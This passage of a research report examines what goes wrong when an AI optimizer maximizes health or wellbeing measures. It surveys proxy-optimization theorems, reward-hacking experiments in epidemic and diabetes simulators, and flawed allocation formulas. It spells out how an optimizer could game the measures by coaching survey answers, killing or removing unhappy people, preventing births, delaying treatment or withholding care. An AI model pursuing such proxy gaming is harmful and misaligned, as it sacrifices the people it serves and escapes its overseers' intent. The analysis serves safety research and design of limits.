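Which choice is better depends on whether the neutral point is above or below about 3.7, and survey estimates fall on both sides. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) lists eight estimates, from 0.56 to 6.05, averaging 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. One British pilot survey produced an estimate of 1.26 from a question about the score at which life stops being worth living, and 5.30 from a question about the score at which satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance.

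The government's figure of 1 is poorly supported. Its survey evidence came from a study of only 75 people and suggested a figure of 2. The discussion paper justifies the lower figure partly on the grounds that far more people give scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. That argument is weak, because someone who would rather be dead may stay alive for her children or out of fear.

The choice affects how real charities compare. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022), in *The elephant in the bednet*, compared malaria nets, which mostly save young children, with group therapy for depression. The nets were 1.3 times better on one set of assumptions and 12 times worse on another. The nets were better only if the neutral point was below 1 and a death counted as the loss of all the wellbeing the child would have had. Plant and his colleagues have since updated many of the estimates, but the comparison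 still depends on philosophical assumptions.

An optimizer would apply the neutral point to everybody. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) surveyed 2,068 British adults, 20% of whom scored their own lives at 4 or below. With a neutral point of 5, the death of any of these people would count as a gain unless they were likely to become happier or others would grieve enough. With a neutral point of 2, the same would be true of the 4% who scored 0 or 1. That group is around 1% in official statistics, so the choice of survey would also affect how many deaths the optimizer would count as gains.

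Setting the neutral point at 0 removes this incentive, but then no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony. It also strengthens the incentive to add people, because every life scoring above 0 raises the total, which leads back to the repugnant conclusion.

Using the average score avoids the need for a neutral point. But in Layard and Oparina's sample, removing everyone who scored 4 or below would raise the average from about 6.2 to 7.1.

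### How people answer, and how to change their answers

Adding up points assumes that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this with experiments and found that most departures from even spacing are small. They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change sign under some plausible uneven spacing, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. Relative sizes were less reliable than signs. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially with the spacing. An optimizer needs relative sizes because it has to compare one use of money with another.

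People also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Scale use varied substantially among the workers and was correlated with demographic characteristics. If one group gives higher scores than another for equally good lives, a WELLBY maximizer will put more value on keeping the higher-scoring group's members alive.

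These errors arise in an honest survey, but an optimizer could also set out to change the answers. At £13,000 a point, persuading 50 million adults to answer one point higher would count as a benefit of £650 billion a year. Coaching would be harder to detect than with EQ-5D, because a nurse can check whether a patient who reports no trouble walking can walk, but nobody can check whether a life satisfaction score is accurate.

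An optimizer could raise life satisfaction scores by lowering people's expectations, and their answers would still be sincere. *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* cites evidence that a rise in other people's incomes can make someone less satisfied, so an optimizer could raise scores by hiding the wealth of the rich from the poor. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the broader problem that institutions may shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives. For example, a school that taught children to want very little might raise their reported satisfaction for decades.

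The most direct way to raise life satisfaction scores is a drug or implant that makes people content with whatever happens to them. Someone who sincerely rates her life 10 out of 10 cannot score any higher, so the optimizer would have no reason to give her anything beyond what she needs to stay alive and keep answering the survey.

### Life expectancy weighted by satisfaction

*Well-Being Adjusted Health Expectancy* (Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy, 2022) uses life satisfaction more cautiously. Its measure is a version of healthy life expectancy, calculated by the Sullivan method, that counts a year in full health as 1. A statistical model weights each worse health state by comparing the life satisfaction of people in that state with that of people in full health. The weights therefore come from people who live with an illness rather than people who imagine it.

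However, the weights depend on the gap in life satisfaction between healthy and ill people, and an optimizer could close that gap by making ill people more satisfied or healthy people less satisfied. If people live 79 years, 13 of them in poor health with a weight of 0.7, the measure is 66 + 0.7 × 13 = 75.1 years. If healthy people became as dissatisfied as ill people, the weight would rise to 1 and the measure to 79 years, although nobody would be better off. Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy designed the measure to describe populations, and it is much safer for that purpose than as an optimizer's objective.

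### Fair innings and severity weights

In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed weighting QALYs by how people's lifetime health compares with a "fair innings", the number of healthy years in a normal lifetime. QALYs count for more when they go to people who can expect to fall short of it, and for less when they go to people who have already passed it.

NICE's severity weights depend only on patients' future health. Under its 2022 rules, NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 if patients on existing care stand to lose at least 85% of their remaining QALYs, or at least 12 QALYs, to their illness. It multiplies them by 1.7 if the loss is at least 95%, or at least 18 QALYs.

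The two approaches can disagree about who is worse off. Suppose one illness will cut an 80-year-old's remaining QALYs from 6 to 0.2, and another will cut a 30-year-old's from 40 to 30. The 80-year-old loses 97% and gets a weight of 1.7, while the 30-year-old loses 25% and gets no extra weight. Counted over whole lives, the 30-year-old is worse off, because they can expect fewer than 60 QALYs in total and the 80-year-old may already have had 70.

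Measured severity also depends on the quality weights used. Before adopting the new UK value set, NICE commissioned a study of how it would change the number of decisions that qualify for extra weight.

Weighting gains by severity gives an optimizer a reason to let people get worse. Suppose treating a patient early would add 10 QALYs with a weight of 1. If the optimizer waits until the illness qualifies for a weight of 1.7, treatment adds only 7 QALYs, but they count as 11.9. Clinicians would object to such a delay, and a committee that judges one drug at a time has little opportunity to plan it, but an optimizer that controlled both the timing and the treatment could do it routinely.

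### Adding up square roots

A prioritarian social welfare function avoids that problem by scoring how people's lives turn out instead of weighting each treatment. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar and leading advocate of the approach, adds up a value for each person's lifetime wellbeing that rises more and more slowly as the lifetime gets better. A simple version for health is

score = sum of √(lifetime QALYs)

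Letting someone deteriorate now lowers the score, because that person ends up with fewer QALYs.

The square root also changes the ranking of the three equally expensive programmes from the start of the report. Assume that the 80-year-olds have each had 70 QALYs, and that the people with a disability would otherwise have 60 over their lifetimes.

| Programme | QALYs gained | Lifetime QALYs per person | Gain in score |
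|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 80-year-olds | 56 | From 70 to 75.6 | 3.3 |
| Two newborns | 135 | From 0 to 67.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 people with a disability | 200 | From 60 to 62 | 12.8 |

A QALY maximizer would help the people with a disability, but the sum of square roots favours the newborns, who would otherwise have almost no QALYs. If the people with a disability could expect fewer than 36 lifetime QALYs, the sum of square roots would favour them too.

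There is some public support for a curve of this shape, though for life satisfaction and not QALYs. Layard and Oparina set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked respondents to rate the other steps. The median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49, close to what a square root implies. Weights like these can reverse a decision between raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second option produces the larger unweighted gain, but if the step from 8 to 9 has a weight of 50, the first is better by 100,000 to 75,000.

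The size of the weights is much less certain. In the same survey, 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers showed no extra concern for the worse off. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles. Layard and Oparina compare the two studies. By their own estimates, raising one person's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth about as much as raising two people from 8 to 10. By the estimates from the gambles, it is worth as much as raising between 8 and 50 people from 8 to 10.

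For life satisfaction, official British practice is closer to no weighting. The *Green Book* recommends weights for income, so that a pound for a household on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for a household on the median, but the discussion paper values a point of life satisfaction the same for everyone. In *The misery equation*, the economist Paul Dolan wants governments to maximize WELLBYs with extra weight for people who have the worst experiences or the shortest lives.

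Taking the square root of each person's lifetime QALYs does not protect individuals from being sacrificed. In the earlier example, a surgeon kills a healthy person with 40 QALYs left to give five patients 9 QALYs each. If all six have had 36 QALYs so far, the victim's score falls from √76 to √36, a loss of 2.7. Each patient's score rises from √36 to √45, a gain of 3.5 across the five, so the killing still raises the total score.

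For births, the square root makes matters worse. One life of 64 QALYs scores 8, while two lives of 32 score 11.3 and 64 lives of a single QALY score 64. An optimizer with control over births would therefore prefer many short lives to a few long ones, an incentive that total QALYs do not create. (Like total QALYs, the sum still favours preventing extinction. A lifetime total below zero has no real square root, so the formula needs a separate rule for the worst lives.)

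Giving extra weight to low scores also increases the gain from manipulating them. If the measure is the sum of the square roots of life-satisfaction scores, coaching someone to report 9 instead of 8 adds 0.17, while coaching someone to report 1 instead of 0 adds a full point. The optimizer would put most effort into changing what the most miserable people report.

### Caring only about the worst off

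As the curve bends more sharply, the sum depends more on the person with the least, and in the limit it depends only on that person. Layard and Oparina associate this limit with John Rawls, although Rawls's principle concerned things like income and opportunity, not happiness. An optimizer that maximized happiness in this way would spend a whole health budget to give the worst-off person one more pleasant hour, even if the same money could save a million others.

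If the score is lifetime QALYs, the worst-off person is usually a baby who dies at birth. As long as one such death is unavoidable, the minimum stays near zero however much anyone else is helped, but ending births would raise it. If the score is current life satisfaction, an optimizer could raise the minimum by killing the least satisfied person, then the next least satisfied.

### Lists of indicators

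Another response is to use several measures instead of a single number. The UK's national wellbeing statistics cover ten areas of life, including health, relationships and the environment. In 2026 the ONS added a shorter headline set of seven measures: life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, young people not in education or work, GDP per head, trust in government, and greenhouse gas emissions per head.

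A list like this makes it harder to hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another, but it can still have gaps. None of the seven measures counts deaths, and all are averages, shares or amounts per person. An optimizer could therefore improve at least six by removing people who were ill, poor, unhappy, distrustful or out of work. Four are based on survey answers, which the optimizer could improve by coaching respondents.

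A list also leaves open what to do when the indicators conflict, as when a new airport would raise both GDP and emissions. The *Green Book* leaves this to decision makers, telling them that no summary number is enough to judge value for money and that they must balance measured benefits against risks, effects on different groups, and things nobody can price. A minister can do that case by case and answer for the result, but an optimizer needs a rule. If it may act only when no indicator gets worse, a trivial rise in emissions could block a cure for cancer. If it may trade one indicator for another, someone has to set the rates of exchange, and fixed rates turn the list back into a single total.

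## Proofs and experiments on maximizing an imperfect measure

Every health measure omits something or gives it the wrong weight, yet a vaccination campaign can improve both the measure and people's lives. Whether maximizing a measure does harm depends on how far the optimizer pushes it and what the optimizer can sacrifice to do so. Some of this can be proved mathematically, and there is also evidence from simulated epidemics and patients, and from formulas already used to decide who gets care.

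### Luck, extremes, interventions and other people

Manheim and Garrabrant call the mildest of their four Goodhart effects *regressional*. Suppose 200 hospitals differ in true quality, the errors in measuring quality vary just as much, and both follow a bell curve. The hospital with the best score will on average appear better than the mean by 3.9 standard deviations of true quality, but only about half of that gap will be real. It is still the right choice, because no other hospital has a higher expected quality.

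The other three effects can do more damage. Lower blood sugar usually means better-controlled diabetes, but blood sugar that is too low can make a patient lose consciousness (an *extremal* effect). People who walk more tend to be healthier, partly because illness keeps people at home, so making ill people walk may raise their step counts without improving their health much (a *causal* effect). If a health service pays clinics for each patient whose high blood pressure they bring under control, a clinic can earn more by diagnosing the condition in healthy people (an *adversarial* effect).

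Luck can also do serious harm if very large errors are common enough. If errors follow a bell curve, one of six standard deviations is about a million times rarer than one of three. Some errors have heavier tails, and the last column below assumes that doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer.

| Reported score | Expected true score with bell-curve errors | Expected true score with heavy-tailed errors |
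|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is almost certainly a mistake, and choosing the programme with that score is little better than choosing at random. Searching through more programmes makes this worse, because it turns up larger errors. The mistaken cost estimate for treating intestinal worms is the kind of error such a search would find.

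Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in 2024 about AI systems trained to earn a reward. Developers often penalize such a system for departing from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some behaviour earns an arbitrarily high reward with only a small penalty while doing no more good than the original behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty continues to increase that value. The first result is a warning about measures with heavy-tailed errors, but the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails.

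### What happens to the goods a measure omits

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a theorem about omitted goods that does not depend on errors. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, restates the theorem and examines what follows from it.

In the model, the world has several features, such as health and liberty, each with a lowest possible level. Raising any feature uses limited resources, and the proxy measures only some of them. According to the theorem, if an optimizer's choices settle on an outcome with the highest feasible proxy score, that outcome has every omitted feature at its minimum.

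The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the feasible outcome with the highest proxy score leaves an omitted feature above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would not change the score, but it would free resources that the optimizer could use to increase a feature the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so the original outcome did not have the highest feasible score.

Neth illustrates this with two goods, which we can read as health, x, and everything else, y. Neither can fall below 0, the true value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

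2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The best outcome is an even balance, with x and y both about 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. Suppose an optimizer starts from 3 of each and maximizes x alone, giving up y only when it has to:

| Health, x | Everything else, y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
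| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the optimizer uses spare resources, and things get better. By the end, it gives up one unit of everything else to gain 0.08 units of health. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that maximizing health was a good policy.

The same end point raises true value from 4 to 4.25 for a world that starts with 2 of each. The theorem therefore shows only that omitted goods end up at their minimum, not that maximizing a proxy makes things worse.

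To show that actual harm follows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it says that the feasible outcomes above any given level of true value form a bounded set. They prove that under this condition the true value ends up below any chosen level, provided that some omitted good can fall far enough. If y could fall to −5 in the example, the optimizer would reach a health level of 4.32 and a true value of −0.68. If y could fall to −100, the true value would be about −96.

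Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted goods can go, and a floor on them may prevent it, as it does for the world that starts at 2 and 2. It is too strong because it excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we squeeze the true value in the example into a scale from 0 to 1, the condition fails, but the optimizer still makes the same mistake.

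Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible outcomes have more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and any feasible outcome with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually be worse than doing nothing. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets both conditions, and the one that starts at 2 and 2 meets only Minimal Balance.

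Actual Balance is easy to accept for health measures in a country where life is fairly good. Most people there would rather live as they do now than live somewhat longer with no liberty. Actual Balance is harder to accept where half the children die, since almost any outcome with good health might be better than the present one. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against giving an optimizer a health objective in a rich country than in a very poor one.

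The model also assumes that reducing an omitted good always frees resources. But some omitted goods, such as friendship, help to produce health, so cutting them would reduce health. An optimizer would keep as much of these goods as health required, and the theorem applies to any amount beyond that.

### Wrong weights do less harm than omissions

A measure can include everything and still weigh it wrongly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) calls this *misweighting*, and Neth notes that the theorem does not cover it. We can see the difference by giving the optimizer in the example some credit for y:

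| Objective | Health, x | Everything else, y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3x + y | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 10x + y | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| x only | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Valuing everything else at a third of its proper weight reduces true value by 0.4 units, while omitting it reduces true value by 2.4. This suggests that a rough weight for liberty would protect it better than leaving it out until somebody found the right one. But this protection depends on each additional unit of health requiring a larger sacrifice of everything else. If the sacrifice were always the same size, an optimizer with the wrong fixed weights could give up all of one to maximize the other.

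Rising costs also mean that an optimizer can waste a lot even when health is all that matters. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates a health system in which extra effort by providers brings diminishing returns. Across its settings, average health varied only between 0.95 and 1.02, while average treatment cost ranged from 8.23 to 16.41. In the settings most strongly driven by quality, the system became insolvent because it kept buying effort that barely improved health.

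### Simulated epidemics and simulated patients

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and learns a *policy*, or rule for acting, that earns more reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this method to study faulty rewards, including in simulators of an epidemic and of diabetes treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same two simulators to test a definition of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy but poorly on the true objective.

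By their definition, a proxy must be correlated with the true objective under some ordinary policy, which excludes the trivial case of an objective unrelated to the goal. Reward hacking occurs if a program trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the ordinary policy did.

In the epidemic simulator, the program receives test results and sets the level of restrictions on a population facing COVID-19. Its proxy includes infections and economic damage but omits the political damage from restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, the program gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true objective is to reduce the patient's health risk, and the proxy is to reduce the cost of treatment. The table gives the median true score from five training runs, where scores closer to zero are better.

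| Policy | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true objective | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy made the true score more than twice as bad in the epidemic and eight times as bad in diabetes. The proxies were correlated with the true objectives under the ordinary policies, so both would have passed a check on past data. Training on the true objective easily beat the ordinary policies, so optimization itself was not the problem.

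*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the epidemic program kept strict restrictions in place even when few people were infected. We would expect this from the theorem, since the reward left out the main reason to lift them. In the same paper, the diabetes program reduced spending but not the patient's overall health risk. Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving only slightly less insulin than the ordinary policy at each step can leave blood sugar far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulate.

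Only the epidemic result concerns a health objective that crowds out other goods. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy omits health. The scores have no natural unit, so they cannot be converted into deaths or QALYs, and the size of the damage in the epidemic depends on how heavily the designers weighted political cost. The experiments still show that ordinary training methods produce these failures without being instructed to.

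A faulty reward can also do harm before an optimizer reaches an extreme. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that training can stall at a bad option with a mediocre proxy score. Suppose a program's current treatments average 3 points on the proxy, a useless treatment scores 6 and the best treatment scores 10. Training may stall near the useless treatment because it scores above the current average, even though the best treatment scores highest.

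Even an accurate objective may not be the best one to train on. *medR* (2026) compares rewards for programs that learn intensive-care treatment from past records. A reward based only on whether patients died did significantly worse than the alternatives on a test of agreement among survivors. Patients can survive poor treatment or die despite excellent care, depending on how ill they are, so deaths contain little information about individual decisions. The study instead rewarded signs that a patient was becoming stable and used mortality only to judge the finished policy. That seems sensible, since the program never optimizes the number its designers use to check it.

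### Five years of benefit from a new liver

The United Kingdom has used a predictive formula to allocate livers since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected benefits as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. When a suitable liver becomes available, a computer estimates how long each compatible patient would live with and without it. The difference is the patient's transplant benefit score, and the patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer.

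However, a 2021 methods paper by NHS Blood and Transplant explains that both estimates stop after five years. Suppose an older patient would live for 1 year without a transplant and 15 with one, while a younger patient would live for 3 years without it and 35 with it. The older patient would gain 14 years and the younger one 32. But within the five-year window, the older patient gains 4 years and the younger one only 2, so the older patient gets the liver.

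In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" and that more expected years of life are lost when a young person dies. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reports this warning and traces the problem to what the formula predicts, not to the patient data it uses.

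Researchers later modelled scores with data from 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures, but the formula gave them very different scores:

| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days lived without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days lived with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
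| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same across patients, because most patients of any age survive for five years. The ranking therefore depends mainly on who is likely to die soonest without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients would have needed to be urgently ill. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The modelling supports a strong disadvantage for younger patients, but it does not quite support his claim that none of them could get priority.

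The developers said they chose the limit because five years of data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Supporters of the scheme also point out that in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after transplantation did not get worse. The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10–11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that any reduction in deaths may have come from identifying urgent cases better or from moving to a national list, since the prediction of survival after transplantation hardly affects the ranking.

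The formula also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, so cancer patients rarely received livers through it for most of the first three years. The predictions for the two groups came from separate models based on different patients, which may be why nobody noticed the fault by inspecting either model. The transplant service updated the estimates in October 2022. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so its statisticians had to replace the observed survival curve for the later part of the five-year window with a simulated one that they considered clinically realistic.

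A longer window would help younger patients, but it would rely even more on such guesses and move livers away from people who will die soon without one. Maximizing total life-years and rescuing the most urgent cases are different aims, and the balance between them in the five-year score seems to have come from the available data. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of liver charities asked for more weight on years gained after the fifth, and for quality of life to count too. One patient wrote "I wasn't living; I was existing" about waiting more than three years.

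According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a review of the scheme then recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, an appeals process, and no use of age without adjustment. The charity welcomed this but complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been implemented after more than five years. *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, December 2025) reported that the review was complete and that work was moving to implementation.

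None of this required a hospital to manipulate the score. The formula worked as defined and could change only the order of a list.

### Cost as a proxy for need

An algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs went wrong in a similar way. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted patients' future healthcare costs as a measure of their need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

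Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. A white patient qualifies with five illnesses, while a Black patient needs seven. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the costs reflect the unequal treatment.

The algorithm only ranked people by cost, but a program that minimized cost could improve its score by withholding care, much like the program in the diabetes simulator. Withholding care would also make the program's record look better, because patients who received less care would appear to need less.

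### Language models and medical priorities

A language model's choices may imply a health objective even if no one has given it one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much models valued different outcomes and calculated exchange rates between them, including how many lives in one country were worth as much as a life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

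The calculation fits a logarithmic curve to each kind of outcome. On such a curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas a QALY total weights every additional QALY equally. An optimizer that really had these logarithmic values would pass up a good chance of saving many more people to be sure of saving a few.

A model probably does not have one fixed set of exchange rates. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the deployment setting. A ranking that depends on the setting would be poor evidence of stable values, so the study then tested 50 outcomes, including an averted death and an added life-year in each of seven regions.

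*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on cases in which principles of medical ethics conflicted. All of them chose justice more often than benefiting the patient or avoiding harm. In their answers, justice usually meant dividing resources equally, and less often giving more to people with greater need. Equal division is very different from maximizing QALYs, but it can also fail patients. If a rare disease costs £100,000 per person to treat, giving every patient in the country £1,000 would not cover treatment for anyone who has it.

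*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on a measure closer to a health objective, the life-years gained per preventive service they prioritized. Some models scored higher by being more selective, but covered fewer useful services. Suppose one service adds a year of life and four others add half a year each. Recommending only the first gives an average of 1 year per service, while recommending all five gives an average of 0.6 but adds three years in total. A model trained to maximize the average would learn to leave out the other four.

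Copying people's answers would not provide a clear objective either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that earlier research on kidney allocation found that individuals' answers were diverse and unstable. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models' decisions with human ones in the same setting, and says researchers have studied such ethical choices less than models' medical knowledge.

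Answering a question about one patient also differs from searching for the policy with the best score. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) describes a system closer to such a search. Its agents communicate with one another, propose limits on travel between regions and screening for arrivals, and see how their decisions affect a simulated epidemic before they choose again. The measure used to judge the outcome matters much more in a loop like this than in a single answer.

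### The step to a powerful optimizer

The programs in the two reward-hacking simulators had very little power. One could set restrictions and the other could give insulin. Neither could falsify a test result, choose who counted as a patient or affect births. The epidemic experiment bears directly on only one of the five tests, the one about unmeasured goods.

The theorem has no such limit on power, but it describes only the outcome an optimizer eventually reaches, not how long that takes, whether the optimizer makes mistakes, or whether anyone stops it. Neth expects growing computing power to increase the pressure on proxies, and points out that a system used across the planet could do more damage than one person. Both forecasts are plausible, but neither is part of the proof.

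The claims about births and extinction follow from the definitions of the measures and need no experiment. A world without people has no deaths and no DALYs, so no other world ranks above it on either measure. Predicting that a capable system would act on this ranking requires further assumptions, namely that it pursues the measure consistently, can change the population, and has no other aim or safeguard strong enough to prevent it. The models that preferred equal shares were not pursuing a single health total, but their answers are weak evidence of how a system trained for years to reduce one would behave.

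Researchers could test part of the assumption inexpensively by giving a program control over both medicine and contraception in a simulated country and rewarding it for reducing total DALYs over a century. Births would probably fall, since fewer people would mean fewer total DALYs, and the experiment would show how much training the program needed before it started reducing births.

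## Ways to limit an optimizer that is given a health measure

If a program rewarded for reducing DALYs started preventing births, its designers could give it a different objective or limit how it pursues the current one. Every alternative objective considered so far also has faults, so a lot of research is about limits.

### Forbidden actions

The simplest limit is to ban certain actions, such as killing, coercion and control over births, and let the optimizer maximize QALYs in any other way. The bans must take strict priority over the QALY total. If killing someone only subtracts 1,000 QALYs from the score, the optimizer will kill whenever doing so gains more than 1,000. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a way to enforce this priority, in which the system compares options on the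 most important rule first and uses lower-ranked aims only to break ties.

Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Almost every operation has some chance of killing the patient, so an optimizer that had to minimize that chance before considering anything else would never choose surgery. The designer could instead allow a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 per patient, but across a million patients that permits 1,000 deaths. The optimizer would accept that risk wherever doing so improved the score.

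The meaning of "killing" is also vague. Suppose an optimizer that minimizes DALYs would score better if an 86-year-old with arthritis died now. A ban on killing would stop it from poisoning her, but it could still cancel her heart medicine. Extending the ban to all preventable deaths goes too far, because a health service with a limited budget cannot prevent them all. Leaving treatment decisions to doctors and patients is more sensible, though the optimizer would then have a reason to influence those decisions.

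Births raise the same difficulty. An optimizer that was forbidden to sterilize anyone could still lower the birth rate by advertising childlessness, closing fertility clinics and building only one-bedroom flats. A ban on every policy that lowers the birth rate would also stop free contraception. Changing the objective so that births do not affect the score helps more. This removes most of the incentive to prevent births, although the optimizer might still discourage them to free maternity wards for other patients.

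Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints simply shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. This is fair, but some constraints are much easier to write than a complete account of human welfare. Bans do most to prevent extinction and the cruder forms of replacement. They do little to prevent relabelling and selection unless the designer foresees each method.

### Floors under several measures

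An optimizer could also maximize one measure while keeping others above a set level. For example, an optimizer that minimizes deaths could be required to keep the population's average quality weight at or above 0.8, which would prevent it from sedating everyone. In the older UK value set, someone who cannot leave bed, wash or carry out usual activities, but has no pain or anxiety, has a weight of 0.028, so sedating the whole population would cut the average almost to zero.

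A floor protects a good only if somebody measures that good. We can show how much this matters by adding liberty as a third good to the earlier example of health and everything else. Health (x), liberty (y) and everything else (z) each start at 3 and cannot fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28. The optimizer maximizes only health, while true value is the sum of all three.

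| Floors | Health | Liberty | Everything else | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 0 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Liberty at 3 | 4.25 | 3 | 0 | 7.25 |
| Liberty and everything else at 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 3 | 9.58 |

The starting point is worth 9 and the best possible outcome 9.67. Floors under both other goods therefore bring the optimizer close to the best outcome, while a floor under liberty alone still leaves the world worse than it began. We would expect this from the theorem Neth examines, since a set of measures is itself a proxy that omits some goods.

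Population size is easy to omit when setting floors for health measures. Life expectancy, average quality weight and average life satisfaction are all averages, so an optimizer could keep each above its floor while the population shrank. A floor under population size would help with the extinction test. Floors can also help with relabelling if the measures come from separate records, because recording heart deaths as senility doesn't change total deaths.

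The floors must also stay fixed. If officials reset a floor every year at 2% below the previous year's result, an optimizer that reduced the protected good to the floor each year would halve it in about 34 years.

### Stopping before the maximum

A *satisficer* stops once a measure reaches a target, such as a life expectancy of 85. It has no reason to sacrifice other goods for a few more weeks of life. But it can accept any method of reaching the target, including false records, and it might build a maximizer to do the work. It may also keep acting indefinitely to become more certain that it has succeeded. Eckersley thinks a designer could probably prevent this by rounding off the estimated probability of success or by subtracting a small penalty for each further action.

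*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes replacing the target with acceptable ranges on several measures. If an action would overshoot a range, the program chooses at random between it and another action that brings the expected result back into range. This still permits gambles, since an even chance of a life expectancy of 68 or 100 satisfies any range that includes 84. The method can treat the probability of an undesired event as a further measure, which would limit the risk of events the designer had thought of.

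*Quantilization* limits the program's search for a policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. The designer starts with ordinary policies and the probability that a health official would choose each one. The program ranks the policies by the health measure and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes reducing cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness. A maximizer might do this, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to, because hardly any official would choose such a policy.

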